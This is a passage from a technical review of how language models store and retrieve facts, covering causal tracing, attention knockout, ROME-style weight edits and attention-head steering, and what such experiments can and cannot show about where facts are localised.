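Meng and colleagues had already repeated causal tracing on several other models, the largest being GPT-NeoX with 20 billion parameters. The early and late sites appeared in all of them. In GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, though, attention in the first layers at the last subject token mattered more than in GPT-2 XL. They suggested that attention may store more of the fact in these models, or that models with fewer layers may have to gather the subject's name in just one or two layers.

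The same question came up again when Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, examined 17 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They covered the GPT, LLaMA and Qwen families, along with Qwen and LLaMA models distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They used 100 facts that the models answered correctly and applied three tests at the last subject token:

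| Test | State of the prompt | Change to attention or MLP | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoration | Noisy subject | Put back the clean output | Rise in the probability of the right answer |
| Severing | Noisy subject, with a clean state restored | Hold the output at its noisy value | Share of the restoration effect that disappears |
| Knockout | Undamaged | Set the output to zero in five neighbouring layers | Share of the model's top 50 tokens that relate to the subject |

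In most GPT and LLaMA models, restoring early MLP layers had the largest effect, as Meng and colleagues would predict. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and the DeepSeek model based on it, restoring early attention had a larger effect than restoring the MLP layers. The effect in these two models was also highly concentrated, peaking in the fourth layer.

Choe and colleagues then severed whichever attention or MLP layer had shown the most concentrated effect. The restoration effect fell by these amounts:

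| Model | MLP severed | Attention severed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 83.55% | 8.25% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 83.60% | −0.14% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89.40% | 10.82% |
| GPT-2 XL | 69.52% | 31.32% |

Qwen looks much like LLaMA in this test, but the knockout test again pointed to attention. Blocking early attention in the two Qwen-based models greatly reduced the number of subject-related tokens, whereas in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, blocking early MLP layers caused the clearest drop.

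Choe and colleagues trust the knockout result and conclude that Qwen models store a substantial share of their facts in early attention. They think severing understates the role of attention because information can bypass a severed attention layer by other routes. A more specific explanation is the noise on the rest of the subject. Restoring attention at "Needle" puts back clean information about "Space". Severing has little effect because it replaces one noisy message from "Space" with another, whereas knockout does substantial damage because it removes a clean message.

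A head that only gathers the parts of a name would therefore score high on restoration, low on severing and high on knockout, as Qwen's early attention does. A head that held facts and retrieved them by reading "Space" could produce the same three results, so we can't tell from the disagreement between the tests which kind of head Qwen has. The severing figures for the MLP layers do show that these layers remain important in Qwen, since most of the benefit of restoring the subject's state depends on one of them.

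To measure the knockout's effect, Choe and colleagues counted a predicted token as related to the subject if its meaning was close enough to any word in Wikipedia passages about that subject. This count measures whether the model still produces words associated with the Space Needle, not whether it still knows the city. It also can't distinguish removing stored facts from leaving the MLP layers without the information that identifies which subject to look up, since the count would fall in both cases.

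The model families also don't fall into clear groups. Restoration showed a strong effect of early attention in GPT-2 Large and contributions from both attention and MLP layers across the Qwen family. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, attention had no clear effect under restoration but a marked one under knockout. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model based on Qwen gave inconsistent results. Choe and colleagues compared MLP size, number of heads, attention type, tokenizer and vocabulary size, but none of these explained the differences.

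### Does early attention store the fact or assemble the name?

Later independent work supports Meng and colleagues' second explanation, that early attention gathers the subject's name. A model often receives a word or name in several pieces, which it has to combine before it can look anything up. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) finds that attention focuses more on nearby tokens in early layers than in later ones. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) finds that the second piece of a two-piece word attends strongly to the first piece in the first two or three layers, and that this attention then falls by up to about 90%.

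Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced how a model combines the pieces of a split word. They split words that the model normally reads as one token into two, and compared the resulting hidden state with the one for the intact word. In Llama 2 7B, "po" and "or" combined well into "poor", but "err" and "or" combined badly into "error". They then took the second layer's attention output at "or" from a run on "poor" and inserted it into a run on "error". This moved the later hidden state 53% of the way to the one for "poor".

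Copying only the values from the first piece had nearly the same effect, while copying the attention patterns had almost none. The effect came mainly from the content that attention delivered, presumably because the heads already attended to the first piece in both words.

In a second set of pairs, the words shared their first piece and differed in the last, as in "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od". Swapping the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while swapping the MLP output in the same layer closed 53%. Attention passes on the earlier piece, and the MLP layer combines it with the last one. Busigin and Pinter found the same split between attention and MLP layers in all 12 models they tested.

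When the model fails to combine a word's tokens, it may continue a different word. After "advance" and "d", Llama 2 predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" began "draft" or "diet". If removing early attention also keeps the model from combining the tokens of "Space Needle", the MLP layers will receive a representation of the wrong thing, or of nothing specific. This would be rerouting, because the model would fail to produce "Seattle" even though the fact is intact.

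The timing could also explain why Meng and colleagues saw more concentrated early attention in GPT-J than in GPT-2 XL. GPT-J had mostly finished processing two-piece words by layer 1, counting from zero, while GPT-2 XL took until layer 7. Busigin and Pinter connect the difference to how a model represents word order. Models with rotary encoding, which gives attention direct access to the distance between tokens, needed one to five layers, and models that learn a vector for each absolute position needed five to ten. The number of layers in a model did not account for the difference. But LLaMA and Qwen both use rotary encoding, so the encoding type cannot explain why they differ from each other.

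There is also direct evidence that name assembly does not fully explain Qwen's reliance on early attention. Choe and colleagues repeated the restoration test on 100 prompts with single-token subjects, which have no pieces to join. Early attention still had a stronger effect in Qwen-2.5-1.5B and its DeepSeek counterpart than in the GPT models. They conclude that the reliance on early attention is a property of the model, not a by-product of long names.

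This rules out the simplest version of the rival explanation, but it doesn't establish that attention stores facts. When the subject is a single token, a head at that position can attend to the token, and its clean output then carries information about the subject's identity. Restoring this output puts back some of what the noise destroyed, whether or not the head stores a fact. A more informative test would examine the output of Qwen's early heads before any later MLP layer acts on it. That output should already favour "Seattle" over other cities if the heads store the fact, but not if they only prepare the subject for lookup.

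It is also unclear how far the work on split words applies to names. Busigin and Pinter had to exclude words and names that always consist of several tokens, because these have no single-token version for comparison, and they did not test Qwen. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tried to recover full names from the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They copied the state at a subject's last token into another prompt designed to make the model spell out the name. Along the layers the model needed for the fact, this worked for only 12.9% of multi-token subjects in Llama and 9.1% in Qwen. A model can apparently look up a fact without first forming a state from which it can spell the name. It may still combine the name's tokens in a more limited way, since an MLP layer needs only a pattern distinctive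 enough to match its keys.

There is fairly good evidence that early attention in Qwen takes part in lookup, but only weak evidence that it stores the facts. Assembling names probably accounts for some of its role, but nobody has explained the part that remains in the single-token results.

### More than one path through the layers

In the rest of their study, Hochman and colleagues measured how much processing a subject needs before the model can answer. Using 2,000 facts for each model, they first found the earliest layer after which they could freeze the states at the subject and still get the answer, such as "German" for "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". This layer averaged 4.6 in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen, well before the end of either network.

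They then looked for layers the model could skip. They replaced the states entering a layer with those from a prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English, and carried the Merkel states past that layer to a later one. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need the skipped layer. The shortest routes they found averaged 5.9 steps in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen, counting the initial token vectors as one step. A third of the routes in Llama and 79% in Qwen skipped at least one layer.

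In about 80% of cases, the same fact could also reach the answer by a second, deeper route. Hochman and colleagues consider the common view that facts sit in specific MLP layers too simple. But their experiment moved whole layers at a time, so it cannot separate the effect of attention from that of the MLP at each step. They also found the second routes only by intervening, so it is unclear whether the model ever uses them in normal operation. If these routes are available when the first one fails, though, a model could keep answering "German" after a researcher disables a component it normally relies on.

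Results can also depend on whether the prompt is written or spoken. Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, repeated causal tracing on SpiritLM, a version of Llama 2 with further training on speech. With written prompts, the early site looked almost the same as in Llama 2. With spoken versions, the effects were much weaker and more spread out, even though the researchers kept only prompts that the model answered correctly or nearly so. The model uses the same MLP weights for both, so the difference may reflect poorer access to the facts from speech. It may also come partly from the method, because causal tracing adds noise to the words of the subject, and these are difficult to match to stretches of sound.

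## Edits that succeed in the wrong place

Researchers often check a claim about where a model stores a fact by editing that place. If a change to one layer makes the model put the Space Needle in Paris, that layer seems to have held the fact. ROME's success in editing the middle MLP layers seemed to support the causal tracing results in this way. But the check is informative only if the same edit would have failed elsewhere, and in experiments on MLP layers and attention heads, it often worked elsewhere too.

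### Facts that tracing places in other layers

Meng and colleagues had compared tracing and editing using averages over many facts. Averages can agree even if the two results are unrelated for individual facts, so Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared them fact by fact. They used 652 CounterFact facts that the 28-layer GPT-J completes correctly. Researchers usually edit layers 4 to 9 of this model, but tracing placed many facts elsewhere, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

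For each fact and layer, they measured how much of the right answer's lost probability came back when they restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers. They then used ROME to write a false answer into the layer and calculated

rewrite score = (P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

where P is the probability of the false answer. If an edit raises "Paris" from 0.02 to 0.99, the score is 0.97/0.98, or about 99%. ROME averaged 99% at layer 6, its default in GPT-J, and more than 96% at every other layer tested except the last.

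Facts with a larger tracing effect at a layer were generally no easier to rewrite there, as they should have been if edits worked best where the fact was stored. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. Across all layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

Part of this result may be a ceiling effect, because scores near 100% leave little variation for tracing to predict. But for paraphrased prompts, where there was more to explain, the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variance in ROME's scores, and tracing added just 2.4 percentage points. Tracing did no better for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

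Hase and colleagues also considered whether overwriting a fact was the wrong task to compare with tracing, so they tried four variants, using ROME and three other editing methods. The table covers ROME and ordinary training of five layers with a limit on weight changes. It shows how much of the variance in rewrite scores the choice of layer explained, and how many percentage points tracing added.

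| Aim of the edit, for a fact like the Space Needle's city | ROME: layer | ROME: tracing adds | Training: layer | Training: tracing adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "Paris" | 94.7% | 0.1 | 77.5% | 0.2 |
| Give the answer that the noisy prompt produced | 29.4% | 1.5 | 75.1% | 0.1 |
| Make "Seattle" less probable | 85.7% | 0.0 | 69.8% | 0.2 |
| Make "Seattle" more probable | 88.0% | 0.0 | 42.4% | 1.1 |
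| Answer "Seattle" to the noisy prompt | 42.2% | 0.3 | 63.4% | 3.2 |

Tracing helped a little on the last task, which copies causal tracing most closely, but always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing results.

They suggest this happens because an edit to one layer can override what several others contribute: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Tracing shows where information about the answer is present when the model runs normally, while editing shows where a change can alter the answer, so they don't conclude that tracing is wrong. Their experiments covered short English prompts and two models, GPT-J and GPT-2 XL. Later work on unlearning suggests that choosing layers by where the model looks up facts can help after all.

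### Writing a fact into a layer that never held it

ROME's formula lets an edit succeed even when there is no old fact to replace. The edit needs a key that identifies the subject, but it supplies the new output itself.

Suppose an MLP layer adds nothing about where buildings are. Its coefficients are (1, 0) for the Space Needle and (0, 1) for the Eiffel Tower, and its output matrix W maps both to zero. If C is the identity matrix, ROME's update adds v\*(1, 0) to W, where v\* is the output that leads to "Paris". The layer now produces v\* for the Space Needle and still produces zero for the Eiffel Tower. The edit is precise and successful, even though the layer held no fact about either building. Many layers can provide a suitable key, because the hidden state carries information about the subject from one layer to the next.

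Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found evidence of this mechanism in GPT-2 XL. In layers 20 to 35, they could closely approximate ROME's edits by changing an MLP layer's coefficients along a single direction. That direction had two parts. The first varied between subjects, but the layer's output matrix mapped it to zero, so it normally had no effect on the answer. The second could affect the answer but was normally inactive. The intervention linked the two, so information the layer normally discarded now controlled its output. When they removed the first part, every rewrite score fell below 0.001.

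In a separate task, where the model had to choose between two names, Makelov and colleagues found a direction that changed its answers even after they had replaced the MLP layer's weights with random numbers. They accept that an edit may legitimately work this way, since its purpose is to change the model. But its success doesn't show that the layer had stored the fact.

The old fact can also survive the edit. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) trained a single mask to undo thousands of edits by setting some entries of the edited matrix to zero. They then tested it on edits of facts it had not been trained on. For ROME edits in GPT-2 XL, zeroing 10% of the entries made the original answer more probable than the new one in 82% of cases, up from 0.2% before masking. In 77% of cases, the model's top prediction was the same as before the edit. The mask also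 reversed most unseen edits in Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. One mask cannot contain all the original answers, so the edited models must still have held many of them.

Holmov and colleagues attribute the edits' success to "overattention" in later layers. After an edit, attention contributed much more to the new answer than it had to the old one, while later MLP layers behaved similarly for both. However, they measured how much attention layers added to the answer's score, not the attention weights. ROME had made the signal from the edited layer about 35 times stronger in GPT-2 XL, so heads could have added more to the score without changing where they attended. The results support the view that the edit overrides the old fact on its way to the answer, but they don't show that it does so by changing attention patterns.

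### Adding a vector to attention heads

A similar problem arises with attention heads. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) present a method for making a model's answers more truthful by changing the outputs of selected heads while the model runs. They developed it using TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions.

They gave LLaMA-7B each question together with true and false answers, and recorded the output of every head at the last token. For each head, they trained a probe to tell true answers from false ones. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best was right 83.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They selected the heads with the most accurate probes, 48 out of 1,024 in one main setting, and changed each head's output z to

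z + ασθ

θ is the direction from the average output for false answers to the average for true ones, σ is the typical variation along that direction, and α sets the strength. They added the vector to the output at every new token, without editing the attention pattern.

On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the method raised the main score from 32.5% to 65.1%. The score multiplies truthfulness by informativeness, so a model can't do well by answering "I have no comment" to every question. The added vectors are the same for every question, so they can't contain the individual answers. They must work by influencing how the model uses information it already has, for example by making it less likely to repeat a misconception.

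Steering only selected heads also seemed to work better than steering all of them, scoring 42.3% compared with 35.4% on LLaMA-7B. Li and colleagues concluded that a subset of heads seemed to play an outsized role in truthfulness, but they did not claim to understand how the intervention changed the model's internal representations.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested whether the choice of heads mattered. Using Alpaca, they compared the 16 heads with the most accurate probes against 16 random sets of 16 heads each. With the type of vector Li and colleagues used, the selected heads did much better, and many of the random sets had almost no effect.

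But this comparison favoured the selected heads, because the same recordings determined both which heads to steer and which vectors to add. If a head's output separates true from false answers poorly, the vector derived from it will be noisy. Steering that head could therefore fail because of the noisy vector, even if the head was a good place to edit.

To remove this advantage, Wang and Veitch trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. The training raised the probability of truthful answers relative to untruthful ones. In each layer, the edit added

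(a · o) W b

to the hidden state. Here o contains the outputs of all the layer's heads, and W is the layer's output matrix. The trained vector b is zero except at the chosen heads, and a is a second trained vector that determines how strong the edit is for a given prompt.

With trained edits, the 16 selected heads did nearly as well as a model in which the researchers had trained every layer's output matrices, and the random sets often did too. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 randomly sampled heads one at a time. Five matched the model trained at every layer, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. At that rate, roughly 200 of the model's 1,024 heads would work.

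These edits were less local than "single head" suggests. The restriction to chosen heads applied to b but not to a, so the strength of an edit could depend on what every head in the layer produced. A random head might only have passed on information from the other heads in the layer. This makes the result less surprising and shows why a head with no information about truth could pass an editing test.

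Location made some difference, since 19 of the 24 heads fell short of the best result. The selected heads also kept a small advantage when the model had to rank ready-made answers instead of writing its own. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads may have more to do with what the model "knows" than with what it generates, but they don't consider this rigorous evidence. They studied one model and one broad behaviour, so their experiment doesn't show that individual facts are equally easy to edit through random heads.

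### Comparing chosen heads with random ones

Other comparisons with random heads have had mixed results. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) found random heads substantially worse than heads selected for their direct effect on the output. In *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026), which studied models that process images and text, steering random heads did not reproduce the gains. In *ChainSearch* (2026), which studied step-by-step reasoning, selecting heads by how well their outputs separated two groups of examples had no consistent advantage over random selection. Results that favour the selected heads are weaker evidence than they appear, because random heads may need a different kind of edit. In Wang and Veitch's experiment, random heads also failed until the researchers trained edits for them.

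Random sets can differ greatly from one another as well. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, tested 12 sets of 100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images. They directed each set's attention either to the part of an image that held the right answer or to a wrong part, and compared how probable the right answer became. None of the 12 sets did significantly better than random sets from the same layers. The difference in probability ranged from −0.34 to +0.84 across the random sets, so a tested set could have looked better or worse depending on which random set it was compared with.

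Kadir and Sonntag then blocked the heads from attending to the image at all. For two of the sets, this lowered the probability of the right answer by about 0.12, while blocking any of 250 comparable random sets had almost no effect. The model evidently relied on these two sets, although they were no better than random heads for steering its answers. Kadir and Sonntag used very strong steering, and a small trial suggested that weaker steering might separate the sets better.

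### What would count as evidence

A successful edit shows that some change to a component can produce a new answer. The localisation claim is that the component's existing weights supply the old answer. To get from one to the other, we need to know how often edits succeed in places that don't hold the fact:

strength of the evidence = P(success if the fact is there) / P(success if it is not)

Suppose edits succeed 99% of the time in layers that hold a fact and 96% of the time in layers that don't. A success multiplies the odds that a layer holds the fact by 0.99/0.96, or about 1.03. If edits succeeded only 5% of the time in layers without the fact, a success would multiply the odds by about 20.

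Wang and Veitch suggest that the strongest standard would be to show that a location is unique, or at least necessary. Uniqueness is hard to establish. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found several circuits, or groups of connected components, that each perfectly reproduced the same behaviour in small networks. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that pretrained language models can also have more than one group of neurons sufficient for an answer, although alternatives were less common when the model was confident. Uniqueness is also too strict a requirement for stored facts, since a model could store the same fact twice.

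A component is necessary if the model loses the answer without it. Necessity is better evidence than a successful edit, but it doesn't show whether the component stores the fact or helps the model access it. The knockout of Qwen's early attention has this limitation. A necessity test can also miss a component that stores the fact if the model has another route to the answer. The result can also depend on how the component is removed, as in the 2026 study of neuron circuits, where setting neurons to zero gave completely different results from replacing the same neurons' values with values from other inputs.

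A more specific test is to predict the hidden states before and after the component. This test would also suit Qwen's early heads. If an MLP layer supplies the Space Needle's city, its output should favour Seattle but the state entering it should not. Replacing the incoming state with one for the Eiffel Tower should make the layer's output favour Paris, provided the layer holds that fact too.

*Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) gives an example of good evidence for where a fact is stored, using a model with a separate memory divided into units called experts. For each fact, one expert carried 93% to 98% of the weight in the memory's output, and disturbing a different expert left recall intact. The researchers also checked whether the model used the same expert when the fact was one step in a two-step question, as it should if the fact is stored there. An ordinary transformer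 has no separate memory of this kind, so its facts may be harder to isolate.

Intermediate states can also show that an edited fact differs from one learned in training. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reads a model's most likely next words after each layer. When the prompt was "Elon Musk was born in", a word linked to South Africa first entered the top ten at layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17, the model gave the intended answer, "Germany", but that word was already the top prediction at layer 24, much earlier than the original answer had appeared. This is a single example, though the method could test many edits.

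### Components that shift during training

Even if researchers correctly identify the components a model uses for a task, further training can change which ones matter. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tracked this in Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B. They treated each weight matrix as a component and estimated the causal effect I of every connection between components by changing the signal that passed along it. They then added up how much these effects had changed:

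circuit distance = Σ |I after training − I before training|

The distance was consistently larger for attention than for MLP components. Circuits changed even for tasks the model already performed well, such as choosing the right gendered pronoun.

Some methods first locate the components for a task and then train only those. Chen and colleagues selected 800 components this way and compared them with 800 random ones that had the same mix of attention and MLP matrices. Training either group gave better accuracy on arithmetic than training the whole model, but the located components had no substantial advantage over the random ones. The benefit may have come simply from training fewer weights.

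They suggest that localisation appears to work for factual knowledge because MLP circuits change relatively little. To test this, they trained models to forget either hazardous biology knowledge or the ability to continue a repeated pattern, which depends mainly on attention. The forgetting score is one minus the model's remaining accuracy on the task. The circuit distances come from training the whole model.

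| What the model had to forget | Score, located components | Score, random components | Distance, attention | Distance, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology knowledge | 0.736 | 0.716 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Continuing a repeated pattern | 0.955 | 0.952 | 1.25 | 0.89 |

The located components had a larger advantage on the biology task, as Chen and colleagues expected. But that advantage was only two percentage points, and two tasks are too few to establish a general difference between knowledge and skills.

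In another arithmetic experiment, researchers trained the whole model and identified the components it used afterwards. They then went back to the original model and trained only those components, which worked substantially better than training random ones. This isn't yet a practical method, because finding the components requires a full training run. But it suggests that the choice of components can matter, and that the earlier selection failed because it was out of date.

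Circuit distance measures changes in how strongly components affect one another, so a large distance doesn't mean that stored facts have moved. An MLP layer's effect can change because attention brings it different information. If training mostly altered the routes to stored knowledge, we would expect larger changes in attention than in MLP layers. To confirm this explanation, researchers would have to follow individual facts through training, but Chen and colleagues measured whole tasks.

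## Blocking attention between words: how a stored fact reaches the answer

An attention knockout stops one position in a prompt from attending to another while the model runs. If the right answer becomes much less probable, the model needed information that normally passes between them. Geva and colleagues used this method in 2023 to follow stored facts through GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They tested each model on about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that it completes correctly.

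Causal tracing finds hidden states that contain enough information to restore an answer the model lost when its prompt was corrupted. Attention knockout leaves the prompt intact and blocks attention between chosen words, which tests which connections that information has to cross. Like any change to the attention pattern, it doesn't change stored facts.

### Cutting a connection

Suppose an attention head at "of" gives a weight of 0.5 to "Needle", 0.3 to the first token of the prompt and 0.2 to "of" itself. To block "Needle", researchers set its score to minus infinity before the softmax. Its weight becomes 0, and the softmax raises the other two to 0.6 and 0.4. Geva and colleagues did this in every head across a window of neighbouring layers, nine in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, because information blocked in only one layer could cross in the next. They moved the window through the network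 and measured the relative change in the answer's probability.

Blocking the subject had the largest effect in the middle and upper layers, where it cut the probability by up to 60%, for example from 0.50 to 0.20. Blocking the other words, which express the relation, cut it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. Information about the relation ("is in the city of") therefore seems to reach the last position before information about the Space Needle does. Most of the subject information comes from the subject's last token. In GPT-2 XL, the prediction usually survived when that was the only subject token left unblocked. When only an earlier subject token was left unblocked, the probability typically fell by 50% to 100%.

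The order of the two effects is more reliable than their size. Blocking the first token of a prompt considerably lowers the answer's probability, whatever the token is, and in some prompts the subject comes first. When Geva and colleagues left the first token unblocked, the largest drop from blocking the subject was 40% instead of 60%, and in layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, the drop from blocking the other words was less than 5% instead of about 20%.

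Part of the reason may be that blocking scales up the remaining weights. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, avoid this by setting the blocked weight to zero after the softmax, which would leave the 0.3 and 0.2 in the example unchanged. But the weights would then sum to only 0.5, so this method also shrinks the head's output.

Knockout experiments on other models have similar results. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) finds that in XGLM, EuroLLM and mT5, information about the subject reaches the last position mainly in later layers. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) finds similar patterns in Mamba, a type of network that moves information between words without attention.

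### What the subject's hidden state contains

To see what information the last position could take from the subject, Geva and colleagues converted the hidden state at the subject's last token into a ranking of the vocabulary, as the model does after its final layer. For "Iron Man", the top words in layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". They calculated an attributes rate, the share of the 50 top-ranked tokens that appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words.

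This rate climbed through the layers to nearly 50%. The average of the subject's initial token vectors scored only 4.1% in GPT-2 XL, so the model must add most of these words as it processes the prompt. To find out which layers add them, the researchers zeroed the output of ten neighbouring attention or MLP layers at the subject's last token. Removing early MLP layers cut the attributes rate at layer 40 by about 88% on average, while removing attention layers cut it by less than 30%. This supports the view that fact lookup happens mainly in early MLP layers, at least in the GPT models. Choe and colleagues found a larger role for early attention in Qwen.

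But the associated words are not always correct. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, the top words included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

### Extraction at the last position

The subject's hidden state offers many attributes, and the prompt asks for one. Geva and colleagues converted the output of each attention layer at the last position into a ranking of words. They counted an extraction when the top word matched the model's final answer. The extraction rate is the percentage of prompts with an extraction in at least one layer:

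| Layers tested | Positions blocked | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | None | 68.2 | 76.7 |
| Attention | Subject | 30.2 | 27.8 |
| Attention | Non-subject | 31.5 | 45.6 |
| Attention | All except the subject's last token and the prompt's last token | 44.4 | 34.8 |
| MLP | None | 31.3 | 41.0 |

The attention layers could pick out the answer even when other attributes were more prominent in the subject's hidden state. When an attention layer in GPT-2 XL extracted the answer, that answer ranked first in the layer's output but about 1,000th on average in the subject's hidden state.

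Extraction also depended on the earlier lookup. When the researchers gave later attention layers the subject's hidden states from early layers, the extraction rate fell by up to 50%. Doing the same with the other words lowered it less, which suggests that those words need little processing before the last position can use them.

Geva and colleagues combine these results into a three-step account of recall in which early MLP layers look up facts, the relation passes to the last position, and attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to select and extract the attribute. The account doesn't fit every prompt, since attention layers showed no extraction in almost a third of the GPT-2 XL cases. In the multilingual models, both attention and MLP layers took part in extraction.

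### Heads that contain facts themselves

The three steps suggest a clean division of labour, in which MLP layers store facts and attention fetches them. Geva and colleagues' own analysis of the extracting heads complicates this. They checked whether a head's weights link a subject to its attribute without any help from MLP layers. For a subject token s and a possible answer t, the strength of the link is

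score(s, t) = (eₛ W_V W_O) · eₜ

Here eₛ and eₜ are the model's vectors for the two tokens before the first layer, and W_V and W_O are the head's value and output matrices. A high score means the head, when attending to s, would push the model towards predicting t even if no earlier layer had added anything to s.

At least one head placed the right answer among its ten highest-scoring words for a subject token in 30.2% of extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL, 150 heads did this, mostly in layers 24 to 45. Seven heads that extracted the answer for many different prompts each contained hundreds of associations, such as "Chicago" with "Illinois" and "Norwegian" with "Oslo".

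Some of these links are about the subject itself, such as "iPod" with "Apple". Others seem to be guesses based on part of a name. One head linked "van" in the theologian Philippus van Limborch's name with "Amsterdam", and another linked the name ending "oglu" with "Turkish". In such cases the head helps produce a correct answer without storing a fact about the person.

*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) applied a similar calculation to 20 relations in six models. Elhelo and Geva counted a head as implementing a relation if the right word scored near the top for at least 15% of the known pairs, such as France and Paris. They set the outputs of these heads to zero and tested the model on questions about the relation. In Pythia 12B, accuracy on capitals fell from 97% to 0%, but stayed at 95% when they removed random heads instead. Removing the capital heads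 had almost no effect on control tasks about other relations. The drops were often smaller in Llama 3.1.

This is better evidence than removal alone, because the country-capital pairs were already visible in the weights. But setting a head to zero also stops it from carrying anything that MLP layers have added to "France", so the fall to 0% doesn't show how much of the answer came from the head's own matrices. The scores are also imperfect evidence, since a head that only copied "France" might favour words with similar vectors, possibly including "Paris".

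A single attention head can both move information between words and store facts. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes a head that carries a country's name to the last position. For some countries, the same head's value and output matrices produce the capital from the country's initial vector alone. Proofs about small transformers show that attention matrices can store facts, and this head's behavior suggests that trained models use them that way to some extent. Training or removing such a head could therefore affect a stored fact as well as the movement of information.

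### Subject heads, relation heads and mixed heads

The three-step account implies that the relation determines which attribute the heads extract. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) found a less selective process. They mainly studied Pythia-2.8B, using 106 prompts about ten relations. A word's logit, its score before the final softmax, is approximately the sum of what every head and MLP layer contributes. A head's contribution is a sum over the positions it attends to, so they could calculate how much of it came from the subject and how much from the relation.

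A head counts as a subject head if over ten times as much of its contribution to the right answer comes from the subject's tokens as from the relation's tokens. In a relation head the ratio is reversed, and the remaining heads are mixed. Subject heads add attributes of the subject, often even when the prompt doesn't ask for them. For example, one adds "basketball" when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Relation heads add many possible answers, such as a range of countries, largely regardless of the subject. Mixed heads do both, and MLP layers at the last position behave much like relation heads.

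The right answer wins because it is the word that both kinds of contribution support. With invented numbers for the Space Needle prompt:

| Word | Subject heads add | Relation heads add | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| tower | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Chicago | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Removing the relation heads would leave "Seattle" tied with "tower", even though the model's information about the Space Needle would not have changed. In Pythia-2.8B, subject heads supplied 18% of the answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%. These figures exclude several components that suppress the answer.

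Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of cases in which the relation affected how strongly a subject head attended to the subject. This seems to conflict with the last step of the three-step account, but the results may differ because of how they were measured. Geva and colleagues ranked the combined output of all the heads in a layer. If one head adds "Seattle" and "tower" and another adds a list of cities, their sum puts "Seattle" first even though neither head selects it. Blocking the relation words would then lower the extraction rate, as it did in Geva and colleagues' experiment.

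Newer models also appear to gather the relation from several places. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) trained probes on head outputs just before the model produced the answer, to tell which of five relations a text expressed. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes were right 91% of the time when they used everything the heads had gathered, but only 65% when they used just the part from the subject's last token, compared with 20% for guessing. A probe can show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

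The three types of head are a simplification. Chughtai and colleagues call the boundaries between them somewhat arbitrary. Most of their prompts also ask for common words, such as the names of countries and sports, for which contributions are easiest to measure.

### Information that gets around a block

Blocking the last position from attending to "Needle" doesn't remove information that has already moved from "Needle" to another word. For example, the position at "city" might attend to "Needle" in layer 10, and the last position might then attend to "city" in layer 25. Geva and colleagues blocked attention in several layers at once to reduce this leakage, but this doesn't undo transfers in earlier layers. A large drop still shows that a connection matters, but the model may need the subject even when the drop is small.

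Chughtai and colleagues saw this indirect route in Pythia-6.9B. One head added "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham while attending only to the relation words. When the researchers blocked those words from attending to the subject, the head added the same set of sports for every player, so the correct sport had evidently reached it through the relation words.

He and colleagues studied similar detours in Qwen3-8B, in a task where the model had to copy a person's name from the prompt. They blocked the surrounding words from attending to the name but still let the last position attend to it. The model often gave a different form of the name, such as "J. R. R. Tolkien" for "Tolkien". With two of the five types of prompt, it frequently gave the wrong name or none.

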